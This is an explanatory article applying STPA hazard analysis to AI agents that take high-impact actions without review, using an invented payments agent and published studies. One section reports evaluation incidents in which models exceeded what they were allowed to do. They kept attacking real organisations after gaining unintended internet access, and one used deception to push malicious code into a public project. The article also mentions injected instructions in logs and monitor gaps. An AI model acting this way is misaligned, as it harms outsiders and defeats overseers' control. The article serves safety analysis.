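# Applying STPA hazard analysis to AI agents that take high-impact actions without human review

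## Background: what STPA is and what an AI agent does

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method from safety engineering for working out how a system could cause harm, preferably before building it. Engineers use it in aviation, car-making, medicine, defence and software. Leveson and Thomas (2018), both of MIT, wrote its handbook.

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools that act on real systems. It may fix a bug, answer a customer or move money. Many users now let an agent work without checking each step, so a wrong step can cause damage before anyone notices the mistake. STPA suits this situation because it covers accidents that happen even when every part of a system does its job.

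### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. By itself, the model cannot change anything outside the conversation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests a model as an agent by combining it with a scaffold, a surrounding program that gives the model tools and runs the loop in which it uses them.

The scaffold first gives the model its instructions, including the task, and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The scaffold executes the call and appends the result to the context window, the limited stretch of text the model works from. The model then writes its next call using that result, and the loop continues until the model outputs a question or a message that it has finished, or until someone stops it.

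An agent's tool calls use credentials to access other systems. Credentials are the keys, passwords or roles that identify the caller to a database or cloud service, and they determine what a call can do. A storage service that receives a delete command checks whether the caller has permission to delete, but it cannot check whether the deletion is sensible.

Definitions of an agent vary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as any AI system with tools that allow it to take actions, which would include a system that makes one call and stops. But repeated calls matter for safety because, as Bellay, Balint and colleagues point out in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (2025), an agent keeps consuming text that it wrote itself. A model that correctly rejects a forbidden action may later rephrase it several times, and one of the rephrasings may get through.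 An overfull context window can also make the agent lose track of its task and its safety instructions.

### Acting without review

An agent acts without review when the scaffold executes each call as soon as the model has written it. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming, asks the user to approve every action by default, but users can switch the approvals off. Anthropic found that newer users did so fully in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they have moved from approving actions to watching the agent. Watching works well enough for a long job that drifts off course, but it does little about a single command that takes effect at once. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes a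 statement about a handful of reports that GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when users ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in full access mode and without a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can touch).

Most agent activity is less risky than that. Across Anthropic's public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, though that is still 8,000 in every million. These figures are rough, because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic could not see what review its customers added later in the process.

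AI agents usually run unattended for short periods, but a few run much longer. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, jellyfishresearch found from Claude Code usage data that sessions are very short on average, while the top 0.1% of agents run for more than an hour. In Anthropic's earlier data, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes an experiment with a single uninterrupted run of about 25 hours on an empty code repository.

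These are running times, which readers can easily confuse with task sizes. METR's time horizons measure how long a task would take a human expert, and an agent usually finishes the same task several times faster. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) also uses human time when it reports that 25.6% of sampled Codex users had delegated work that would take a person an estimated eight hours or more.

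### The accident model behind STPA

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of why accidents happen developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT. STAMP treats safety as a control problem. A system stays safe as long as its controls keep its behaviour within certain limits, and accidents happen when those controls are inadequate. Safety is a property of the whole system because it depends on how the parts interact. Leveson and Thomas give the example of airlines that each fly whenever they like. Every flight might be well run, but they could still all arrive over Chicago at five in the afternoon, and inspecting a single aircraft would not reveal the problem.

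Their account of the Mars Polar Lander shows the same problem in a single machine. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs signalled a landing. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody had written them into the software's requirements. The software treated these signals as a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors had behaved as expected, and the software had met its requirements.

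Older methods of hazard analysis focus on component failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each part can fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from the accident and trace back the combinations of failures that could produce it. With both methods, they can assign a probability to each failure and combine the numbers. This works for valves and relays, which wear out at measurable rates and behave much the same on a test bench as in the finished machine. Software does not wear out, and Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that it leads to losses when it does exactly what its developers intended and that behaviour is unsafe in the system around it. STAMP includes component failure as one cause among several, and Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find and more.

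Leveson's description of software fits a language model only loosely, since no developer wrote down what the model should do in each case, but her conclusion still applies. When a tool call deletes the wrong database, the call itself has worked, and there is no broken part to find afterwards. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) say in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that each AI in a system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still contribute to a hazard. Bellay and colleagues reach a similar position by drawing on human error, which safety engineers have long treated as unavoidable but manageable. They propose treating agents' errors the same way, improving the model where possible while designing the surrounding system so that a mistake does less harm.

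### The four steps, worked through on an aircraft's brakes

Leveson and Thomas teach STPA using an airliner's wheel brakes as an example. Before landing, the crew can arm the automatic mode of the brake controller, a computer that then applies the brakes without further action from them.

The analysis begins with losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, here death, injury or a damaged aircraft. A hazard is a system state that, together with worst-case surrounding conditions, will lead to a loss. STPA separates the two because engineers control only part of what produces a loss. The designers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind that might carry radioactive material to a city, but they can control whether the plant releases any, so the release is the hazard. For the aircraft, the hazard is that it comes too close to other objects on the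 ground, and a more specific hazard is that it slows down too little after landing. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, which is a condition the system must meet. In this case, the aircraft must decelerate at a set minimum rate within a set time of touchdown. Other constraints specify what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway, so that the system leaves the dangerous state before a loss follows.

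In the second step the analysts draw the control structure, a model of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. The flight crew is at the top, the brake controller below it and the wheel brakes at the bottom. Downward arrows are control actions, the commands a controller gives to another controller or to a process. For example, the crew arms the automatic mode, and the brake controller sends the Brake command. Upward arrows are feedback, the information a controller receives about what it controls.

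The analysts divide each controller into a control algorithm and a process model. The control algorithm is the rule or procedure the controller uses to choose its commands. The process model is the controller's estimate of the state of what it controls, and feedback keeps it up to date. For the automatic brakes, the algorithm is roughly "if armed and on the ground, brake". The process model must therefore include whether the aircraft is on the ground, with feedback from wheel speed and from switches that register weight on the wheels. A pilot's control algorithm consists of training and procedures, and the process model is the pilot's mental picture of the situation. An arrow in the diagram means only that someone can send a command, not that the recipient will obey it.

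The third step is to find the unsafe control actions, which are those that lead to a hazard in a given context. Leveson and Thomas say this can happen in only four ways.

| How the control action is unsafe | Example with the Brake command |
|---|---|
| Withheld | The controller does not brake during the landing roll, although the crew has armed it |
| Given | The controller brakes during a normal takeoff |
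| Mistimed | The controller brakes too long after touchdown |
| Kept up for the wrong time | The controller stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Whether a command is unsafe depends on the context. Braking is right on landing but dangerous on takeoff, and a command that was unsafe in every context would have no place in the design. The context in each entry must also be the true state, not what the controller believes. "The controller brakes during takeoff" is a proper entry, but adding "because it believes the aircraft is landing" would mix in a cause, which belongs to the next step. Analysts also may not remove an entry because a safeguard exists. The crew could brake by hand if the automatic mode did nothing, but STPA assumes the worst case, in which the crew reacts too late. Each entry is inverted to give a constraint on one controller, such as that it must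 brake during the landing roll once armed.

The fourth step identifies loss scenarios, which explain what could cause an unsafe control action, or cause a safe one to be badly executed, and so lead to a hazard. In the first row of the table, the crew has armed the automatic brakes and the aircraft has landed, but no Brake command comes. One possible cause is that the controller's process model still has the aircraft in the air. This could happen on a wet runway if the wheels skim over the water without spinning up, so that the wheel-speed reading stays too low to indicate a landing. The sensor has measured the wheels correctly and the algorithm has followed its rule, yet the aircraft is running out of runway. In the other type of scenario, the controller correctly sends Brake, but a wiring error keeps the command from reaching the brakes, or a slow actuator applies them too weakly.

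Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner that landed on a wet runway. Its software was designed to stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust in flight. The software did not detect the landing, so it kept reverse thrust locked, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Engineers who find such a scenario during design can address it, for instance by requiring evidence of touchdown that does not depend on the wheels turning, or by adding the case to their tests.

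### Where engineers use STPA

Thomas and Young (2026) report in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* that government bodies, large organisations and supply chains now require STPA, and that the US Air Force spent one to two weeks applying it before flight tests of an aircraft flown by AI. Requiring STPA makes it necessary to define what counts as having done it. SAE International's standard J3307, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), defines the terms, steps and deliverables in 42 pages. Vernacchia, who chaired the task force, reports in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025) that practitioners from more than 47 companies spent five years on the standard. A companion document, J3187, gives guidance on how to carry out the analysis.

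The most useful part of J3307's scope for AI agents is its mention of site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. In that field, the controlled process may be pure data, such as the map behind Google Maps. An agent that edits records or deletes storage acts on the same kind of process. The agent also has two roles in the control structure, because it directs the systems below it while people and other software direct it. Barrett and colleagues also describe this double role.

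The payments agent is an invented example of such a system at an invented online payments company. It can read logs, restart services, edit records, delete storage volumes (the virtual disks that hold the company's data), issue refunds and request access roles that would give its credentials more permissions. An on-call engineer, the person on duty for faults, and an access service that handles the agent's role requests are above it in the control hierarchy. A policy layer, a program between the agent and the company's systems, passes or blocks its tool calls. Reading the wrong log wastes a few seconds, but deleting the wrong volume may destroy the transaction records of thousands of customers, and every component involved could still record the deletion as a success.

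## What counts as an autonomy hazard

When the payments agent deletes the wrong volume and every component logs a success, the deletion is not the hazard, though it is easy to mistake for one. An analyst who records it as the hazard will overlook some of the best remedies.

### Rules for stating a hazard

Leveson and Thomas build a hazard statement from the system, the condition to prevent and the losses that condition can lead to. By definition, the condition must be a system state that leads to a loss in the worst case. It must also be something the designers never want, which excludes states the system needs in order to work. For example, an aircraft in flight can crash, but flight is not a hazard because aircraft must fly to be useful.

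STPA's other rules for defining hazards address common mistakes. A hazard should not name a component. "Brake failure", for example, is only one possible cause of a hazard, and naming it draws attention away from the others. Analysts who start from failures may miss accidents in which no component fails, such as pilots flying a sound aircraft into a mountain. A hazard should also avoid words such as "unsafe", "unintended" and "accidental", because the list of hazards defines what unsafe means. The list should rarely exceed seven to ten entries, and analysts can revise it when later steps turn up something new.

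Most of the usual phrases about dangerous agents fail these tests.

| Usual phrase | What it is in STPA | Nearest proper hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The AI executes a high-impact decision without review | An unsafe control action | High-impact changes are in effect without an independent check |
| The AI holds more access than its task needs | A state, so a hazard | Credentials permit more than the current tasks need |
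| The AI gains unintended access | An event, with a word that gives no test | Credentials permit more than the current tasks need |
| The AI is misaligned | A possible cause | None in particular, since it could lead to many |
| The AI acts autonomously | Normal operation | Automated work runs outside the conditions in which the company has tested it |

Executing a decision is something a controller does at a particular moment. The action exploits one state, in which the agent can take a high-impact action that no check covers, and creates another, in which the live systems contain a change that nobody has checked.

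Excess access is different because it exists whether or not the agent uses it. A strict reader could object that the phrase names a component, the AI. Describing excess access in terms of credentials across the whole system removes the objection and also covers an agent that borrows another program's role.

Whether engineers define a hazard as an action or a state affects which controls they consider. If they invert the action "the AI executes a high-impact decision without review", they get a rule that someone must review every such decision, which is already an approval gate. Leveson and Thomas advise against constraints that specify a solution, because engineers may then overlook better ones. Engineers who start from a hazardous state can also remove the delete permission, keep deleted volumes recoverable for a month or cap how much one run can delete. A state also lasts, so they can check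 for it before anything goes wrong, for example by listing every role the agent holds. STPA addresses the action in its third step, which identifies unsafe control actions.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes a similar distinction at the scale of a society. It describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could acquire, enough capabilities, resources and permissions for a single trigger to cause a serious loss of control. If that state persists, avoiding harm requires the system to go its whole service life without a relevant malfunction, which no complex technology has done. The same reasoning applies to an agent with a single delete permission it doesn't need.

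### Hazards of a coding agent inside an AI company

An autonomy hazard is a hazard that arises because an agent's power to act exceeds the review, limits or means of intervention that cover it. The hazard can appear without any change in the agent if those safeguards weaken, for example because a backup job stops running or the one engineer who understood the agent's requests leaves.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a coding agent that an AI developer uses on its own software. The developer is a composite based on published safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports, mostly by Anthropic and OpenAI, and on laws such as California's SB 53. The agent can write to the developer's code and infrastructure, and potentially to the pipelines that train and evaluate models.

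The analysis assumes a company with automated monitoring, human review before code is merged, sandboxes for at least some agents and a process for handling incidents. Its public sources include OpenAI's report that its monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with a delay of some 30 minutes before review, and Anthropic's figure of roughly thirty summaries a week for human review. The aim is to find the hazards that remain despite such safeguards.

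Carlucci and colleagues name six losses, including loss of intellectual property, revenue and legal standing. The one most specific to this setting is the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code. They then name eight hazards, five of which directly concern autonomy:

- The agent's permissions exceed what its task requires. Tasks change, so a permission that was necessary at noon may be excessive an hour later.
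- The agent's output enters the codebase without effective independent verification. This sounds like an event, but they treat it as a state that can persist: the company must find the unverified code and stop it from spreading.
- Safeguards do not match the model's capabilities or autonomy. This can happen overnight, when the company installs a new model and leaves its monitoring tuned to the old one.
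- The agent works on a problem outside its validated operational profile, the range of work for which the company has established that it is fit.
- The agent acts faster than people can detect a problem and intervene. With a 30-minute delay, an agent that makes one call every ten seconds has made 180 calls before anyone looks.

The other three hazards are that automated filters alone determine which monitoring data people see, that the system under evaluation influences its own evaluation, and that technical dependencies prevent a safe rollback or shutdown. The first two corrupt the information that oversight depends on. The third is also an autonomy hazard under the definition used here, because it removes a means of intervention.

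This list is useful for coverage, but it doesn't show how often these states occur. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and declined to rank the hazards, and they expect other analysts to draw up a different set from the same documents.

### What makes an action high-impact

An action is high-impact if its harm would be large, hard to reverse or borne by outsiders. Any one of these is enough.

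Apollo Research uses two comparable measures to sort loss-of-control scenarios. Severity covers the number of people affected and the degree of harm, and persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. Persistence differs a little from reversibility, since an engineer may be able to stop a leak of customer data within a minute but can't undo the disclosure of what has already leaked.

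The third criterion exists because the organisation that runs an agent also decides which actions count as serious. Carlucci and colleagues similarly keep the developer's losses separate from society's, because a harm that looks like lost intellectual property to the company may look like uncontrolled proliferation to everyone else. On a smaller scale, suppose the payments agent edits one customer's record and her rent payment fails. The company can correct the record in a minute and loses almost nothing, but the customer may face a penalty from her landlord, and she never agreed to let an agent handle her account.

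Whether an action is high-impact also depends on its circumstances. Deleting a storage volume does little harm if a tested backup exists, and restarting a service does more damage on the busiest shopping day of the year than on a quiet night. A fixed list of dangerous commands will therefore misclassify some actions.

### Where other risk taxonomies put autonomy

Existing taxonomies tend to split this hazard across categories. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, separates how a system fails from the hazard that follows. However, it uses "hazard" to mean the resulting impact, such as a data breach, which is closer to a loss in STPA. It lists privilege escalation (gaining more access than one was given) under identity and access management and describes it as a way for attackers to gain control. That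 description poorly fits an agent that asks for an extra role and receives it with no attacker involved, and no category in the framework's table covers an agent that does more than its overseers can check.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), which draws on the work of the audit firm Eticas, has one category for agentic AI, covering tool use, unintended consequences and failures among several agents. A separate category, Autonomy and Agency, covers overreliance and the loss of meaningful human control. This separation suits auditors, who test software and people by different methods. But the autonomy hazard is the combination of an agent with broad deletion rights, which falls under the first category, and a reviewer who has stopped reading, who falls under the second.

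Galdon Clavell and colleagues also compared their taxonomy with 18 other frameworks. They found only a weak match for agentic AI in the EU AI Act and none in ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The frameworks that cover agentic AI directly all date from 2025 or later. A company that follows only the older frameworks could therefore pass its checks without anyone comparing an agent's powers with the oversight it receives.

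### The same hazard from different causes

Incompetence, hijacking by an attacker and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) can each turn an autonomy hazard into a loss. Suppose the payments agent can delete any volume and nothing checks its deletions. It might delete the transaction records because it misread a volume name, because an attacker planted an instruction in a log file, or because deleting them was the quickest way to meet a target for free disk space. Removing the permission would prevent the deletion in all three cases, whereas better training in reading volume names would help only with the first.

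Causes still matter when engineers choose how strong to make a safeguard. A careless agent will usually stop when the policy layer blocks it, but a hijacked or misaligned one may look for a way around the block.

In Anthropic's own tests, three Claude models behaved differently in the same state. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes three incidents, found in a review of 141,006 evaluation runs, in which the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then went back to treating the target as simulated. An internal research prototype concluded that the target was real and stopped, though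 later than Anthropic would have preferred. The open route to real systems was hazardous in all three cases, including the one where the model stopped.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a count of such behaviour in its *Incident Report* in August 2026. AISI staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, they found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used deception to seek approval for it, but a human maintainer refused. The investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

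The rate of ten runs in 122, about 8%, does not show how ordinary agents behave, because AISI had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Some prompts also wrongly implied that the challenge had no permitted solution, although agents overstepped even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The 19 actions are not independent events, because most belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. AISI could not establish to what extent that agent had treated the situation as fictional.

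The report is stronger evidence about the conditions the agents worked in. They needed internet access to download tools, but the access they had also let them contact strangers. AISI had judged that risk acceptable with earlier models and acknowledges that it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as capabilities grew. The evaluation had no dedicated real-time monitoring, and general security monitoring raised the alarm afterwards. In Carlucci and colleagues' terms, permissions exceeded the task, safeguards lagged behind the model, and the agents acted faster than anyone could intervene.

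XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. An evaluator can restrict internet access before that disagreement is resolved.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the on-call engineer approves every request from the payments agent within two seconds. Every high-impact action has formally been reviewed. Carlucci and colleagues include this among their loss scenarios, describing a controller who comes to trust a process because of its past performance and stops examining what it produces. They add that even a careful reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code may confirm the stated intention without assessing the code independently. A review therefore covers an action only if it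 could have stopped a bad one, and the hazard is present in this example. The approval rate isn't enough to judge the review by, since an agent that made only sensible requests would also have all of them approved, so the company needs to know what happens to a bad request.

Suppose the payment service fails at night. The agent has identified the restart that would fix it but must wait for approval from an engineer who is asleep. Customers cannot pay, and the harm comes from the agent not acting. This is a hazard, and Carlucci and colleagues likewise list an agent's failure to run necessary commands among their unsafe control actions. It is not an autonomy hazard, however, because the agent has too little power for the situation. Analysts still have to count the outage as a loss and check each new control against it. Otherwise, every additional approval would seem to have no downside.

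The last case is an agent that issues 500 wrong refunds of £40 each. The company reviews only refunds above £1,000, so nobody checks any of them. No single refund is high-impact by size, but the hazard remains because the agent can pay out £20,000 without review. The size threshold therefore has to apply to totals over a period as well as to single actions. Carlucci and colleagues found a similar gap in published descriptions of how AI developers review code. Reviewers assess individual changes, but the descriptions don't identify anyone who tracks their combined effect. Choosing the period for a total is a matter of judgement, and a daily total would still miss small losses that add up over several months.

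### The payments agent's losses and hazards

For the payments agent, the system is everything the company can control: the agent, the on-call engineer, the access service, the policy layer, and the company's own services and data. Customers and outside banks are part of the environment. The company wants to avoid four losses:

1. Customers or the company lose money.
2. Transaction records are permanently lost or wrong.
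3. Customers cannot make or receive payments.
4. Customers' private data reaches people who should not have it.

The analysis uses four autonomy hazards, each with the numbers of the losses to which it can lead, and derives two constraints from each.

| Hazard | Constraint | If the hazard occurs anyway |
|---|---|---|
| A. Credentials permit more than the current tasks need [1, 2, 3, 4] | Credentials must permit only what the current tasks need | The company must detect the excess and remove it before anyone uses it |
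| B. High-impact changes are in effect without an effective independent check [1, 2, 3] | An independent check must confirm each high-impact change before it can do harm | The company must find the unchecked changes and keep other work from relying on them |
| C. Automated work runs outside the conditions for which the company has validated it and its safeguards [1, 2, 3, 4] | Automated work must stay within those conditions | The company must halt the work or put it under closer supervision |
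| D. Automated activity runs faster than the company can detect harm and stop or reverse it [1, 2, 3, 4] | The company must be able to detect harm and stop or reverse it before a loss follows | The company must slow or hold further activity until oversight catches up |

Hazard C combines two entries from the list by Carlucci and colleagues: mismatched safeguards and work outside the validated profile. Hazard D combines speed with the inability to roll back. The constraint for Hazard B does not prescribe a method. An engineer could approve a deletion in advance, or the storage service could keep the deleted volume recoverable until someone has checked it. The detailed requirements for access, operating conditions and timing appear later, with the controls that enforce them.

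The wrong deletion can involve all four hazards. Suppose the agent's task is to free disk space by clearing old logs. Its role also gives it access to the volumes that hold transaction records (A), and nothing checks its choice against a list of volumes in use (B). The company tested the agent before a migration that changed how volumes are named (C). The deletion takes seconds, and the backup job stopped working last week (D). Meeting any one of the four constraints would have saved the records. The access service could enforce the first constraint and the policy layer could enforce part of the second, but nobody in the example is yet responsible for noticing that the backups have stopped.

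## The control structure around an agent and its unsafe control actions

Drawing the control structure shows who has the job of preventing each hazard, and whether anyone has it at all.

### The payments agent's control structure

Leveson and Thomas derive the feedback in a control structure from each controller's responsibilities. In their aircraft example, the brake controller has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it needs feedback, such as wheel-speed readings, to detect one. The table below applies the same reasoning to the payments agent and the controllers above it.

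| Controller | Control actions | Feedback it gets | What it must believe correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | Assigns tasks, approves or refuses requests, stops the agent | The agent's messages and requests, alerts from the production systems | What the agent is doing, what a requested action would change, whether anyone could undo it |
| Access service | Grants and withdraws roles | The agent's role requests, a log of the roles in use | Which task the agent is working on, what that task needs, when it ends |
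| Policy layer | Passes, blocks or holds tool calls | The text of each call, the record of approvals | What the call would do, whether it needs approval, whether an approval covers it |
| Payments agent | Restarts services, edits records, deletes volumes, issues refunds, requests approvals and roles | Results of its tool calls, replies from the engineer, refusals from the policy layer | Which system it is acting on, what a volume holds, what its task includes, what the engineer has approved |

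An STPA diagram places controllers with more authority higher, whatever route the messages take. The policy layer belongs above the agent because it can block the agent and the agent has no authority to overrule it. A network diagram would put the policy layer below the agent because the agent's calls pass through it to reach the production systems.

Some flaws are visible as soon as the control structure is drawn. Leveson and Thomas mention controllers that lack the feedback they need, feedback that goes to people who cannot act on it, and controllers that can send conflicting commands without noticing. The payments company has all three problems. The engineer must judge whether a deletion is reversible but learns about backups only from the agent. Customer support staff learn about wrong refunds from complaints but cannot stop the agent. The engineer and the agent can both restart the same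 service, and neither sees the other's command in advance.

### The agent's double role

The engineer, the access service and the policy layer control the payments agent, which controls the production systems. The agent therefore needs accurate information about the storage volumes, and its controllers need accurate information about the agent.

An AI agent writes much of the feedback about itself, whereas an aircraft's wheel-speed sensor takes its readings independently of the brake. When the agent reports that it has removed three unused storage volumes, the engineer learns from that one sentence both what the agent did and what state the storage is in. If the agent was wrong about the volumes, the engineer will be wrong about them too.

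The company can fix this by adding feedback that bypasses the agent. For example, the storage service could send the engineer its own list of deleted volumes. In Leveson and Thomas's control structures, a controller can monitor or command a process several levels below it, as pilots do when they brake by hand.

An agent's request for a role is feedback because the agent has no authority over the access service, even though the service responds. Leveson and Thomas treat a pilot's emergency declaration the same way, since air traffic control has to respond but the pilot has no authority over it. Control requires authority and a decision made in pursuit of a goal, so an access service that grants every request automatically controls very little. Although the diagram still shows the service above the agent, the agent is in effect choosing its own permissions.

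Several controllers also act on the agent in parallel. Leveson and Thomas see an advantage in this, because any one of them can act quickly without going through a chain of command. But each may rely on another to do the checking. The engineer may approve a deletion quickly because the policy layer should block dangerous calls, while the policy layer passes any call that carries the engineer's approval.

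### Simpler and broader structures

Carlucci and colleagues use only three controllers for their coding agent. Safety and security oversight is at the top, followed by a software engineer and then the agent. The controlled process is the company's codebase. The engineer can send chat commands, change permissions and kill the running instance. The oversight team can also kill it, or replace its output with a trusted model's. The agent has two control actions, writing code and executing shell commands.

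This structure treats access controls and sandboxes as parts of larger control loops rather than as separate controllers. This keeps the diagram readable, but the diagram then can't show that a policy layer allowed a deletion nobody had approved. A single action called "execute shell commands" also covers everything from reading a log to wiping a disk, so analysts have to use the context to tell these uses apart. When Carlucci and colleagues model the company's governance instead, they use 15 controllers: six human roles, four pieces of infrastructure and five AI systems that monitor, review or block the agent's work. Both structures are acceptable, since Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with an abstract structure and adding detail where the analysis needs it. For the payments agent, that detail includes the access service and the policy layer, because the company can intervene at both.

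Barrett and colleagues list the basic arrangements in which an AI may appear. People can control an AI directly or control a larger system that contains one. They can also work through an automated controller, which may contain an AI, or use an AI to help them make decisions. Managers and regulators oversee the control system, and other systems operate alongside it. The structure changes between development and operation, and hostile people or agents may try to subvert it.

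The payments agent fits several of these arrangements at once. The engineer controls the agent directly by giving it a task, and the agent is the automated controller of the production systems. When the engineer reads the agent's explanation before approving its request, the agent is also helping the engineer decide whether to let it act. Barrett and colleagues analyse only one arrangement in detail, a human controller over a process that contains an AI, during operation. They leave automated AI controllers and AI-assisted humans for later work. Their catalogue of causes therefore covers the payments agent as a controlled process but not as a controller, the role it has when it deletes volumes.

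### Missing controllers in published safety frameworks

Carlucci and colleagues also read AI developers' published safety frameworks as descriptions of a control structure. They used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method related to STPA that looks for gaps in a design that still exists only as a description. For each of 21 control relationships, they recorded who acts, on what and with what feedback. Where the documents did not address a governance question, the researchers recorded an absence rather than guessing.

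The documents were fairly detailed about monitoring and enforcement but much thinner on who is in charge. Four control actions had no named controller:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive internal resources the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and producing the quarterly summaries that California's SB 53 requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model in which the company has lost confidence
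- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The documents also describe four mechanisms that enforce rules: access control, a list of permitted commands, sandboxing, and automated tests that flag changes to security-relevant code. They do not identify who writes the rules for any of them, which matters because a mechanism can work correctly and still enforce an outdated rule.

The third gap is about who can change how widely a company uses a model. An executive safety officer can authorise temporary deployment before a full audit, but Carlucci and colleagues found no named person who can narrow deployment again. Their table weakens this finding somewhat, because it also gives the officer decisions that "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The clearer gap is that no named person can pause or restrict a model already in use. The table also shows no feedback for either of the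 officer's decisions, so it is unclear how the officer would learn that a restriction was needed.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that these controllers may exist in practice, since companies may have undisclosed internal owners. They consider the lack of disclosure most significant for the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, because the law requires both and outsiders should be able to verify them.

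The payments company has similar gaps. Its policy layer enforces rules that have no named author, and nobody monitors the backups. The company can give both jobs to an operations manager, who would write the policy layer's rules, decide which roles the access service may grant, and receive the result of each backup. The manager must be able to narrow the agent's permitted work as well as widen it.

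### Writing the unsafe control actions

Leveson and Thomas write each unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, the type, the control action, the context and the linked hazard. For example, the payments agent (controller) gives (type) the delete command (action) when no task calls for it and the volume holds the only copy of transaction records (context), which leads to Hazards B, D and E.

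A common mistake in describing an unsafe control action is to state the outcome instead of the context, as in "the agent deletes a volume, causing data loss". Engineers cannot turn that description into a useful constraint, because it does not distinguish harmful deletions from the ones the company wants.

Hazards A to D are the payments agent's four autonomy hazards: excess permissions, unchecked high-impact changes, work outside validated conditions, and activity too fast to stop or reverse. The table includes a new hazard, E, because the agent can also do harm by failing to delete something. In hazard E, the payment service cannot complete customers' payments, which can lead to losses 1 and 3.

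| Type | Delete storage volume | Request approval |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The agent does not delete an expired log volume when the disk is full and the payment service cannot record new transactions [E] | The agent does not request approval when its next call will delete the only copy of transaction records [B, D] |
| Given | The agent deletes a volume when no task calls for it and the volume holds the only copy of transaction records [B, D, E] | The agent requests approval when the request names a different volume from the one it will delete [B]; the agent requests approval for harmless restarts when the engineer already has more requests than anyone could examine [B] |
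| Mistimed | The agent deletes the old volume before the copy to the new one is complete [B, D] | The agent requests approval after the deletion has taken effect [B, D] |
| Kept up for the wrong time | The agent continues a clean-up after it has freed enough space and only volumes in use remain [B, D, E] | The agent keeps a request open after a service has started using the volume [B, E]; the agent withdraws a request before the engineer has answered, when the deletion is still going ahead [B, D] |

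When an unsafe control action does not match any listed hazard, Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to look for a missing hazard. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, give an example from a workshop exercise by MIT and Google. Their controller is an engineer who can roll a live service back to its previous version. Rolling back when the current version is causing no trouble did not fit any of their four hazards, so they tentatively added a fifth, that the service cannot maintain its release schedule.

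The rollback exercise also shows that the safety of a command meant to undo harm depends on context. Rolling back is unsafe if the previous version has a security flaw or is incompatible with the database's current structure, but withholding the rollback is unsafe if the current version is corrupting data.

The last type in the table applies only to actions that have a duration, such as a clean-up that works through many volumes, and not to a single delete call. Thomas and colleagues describe a similar case, a rollback that reaches 1% of the service, then 10%, then all of it. An engineer who stops it partway leaves some customers on the faulty version. Carlucci and colleagues list no entries of this type for their seven control actions. They may have treated each action as a single command, but an agent can run a shell command for hours, so the empty column is worth rechecking. Leveson and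 Thomas tell analysts to review every type they have ruled out.

An agent's request for approval is feedback, because it goes up to the engineer, who has authority over the agent. Leveson and Thomas say that mislabelling feedback as a control action rarely affects the results, since the fourth step of STPA examines missing and late feedback anyway. Treating the request as a control action reveals its problems earlier, and the agent does decide when to send it.

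Mistakes in a command's details belong under "given". For a command with an amount, Leveson and Thomas ask when it could be too large, too small or in the wrong direction. The payments agent might refund £400 when only £40 is due. Some refund is due, so an analyst who asks only whether the agent should issue one will miss the error.

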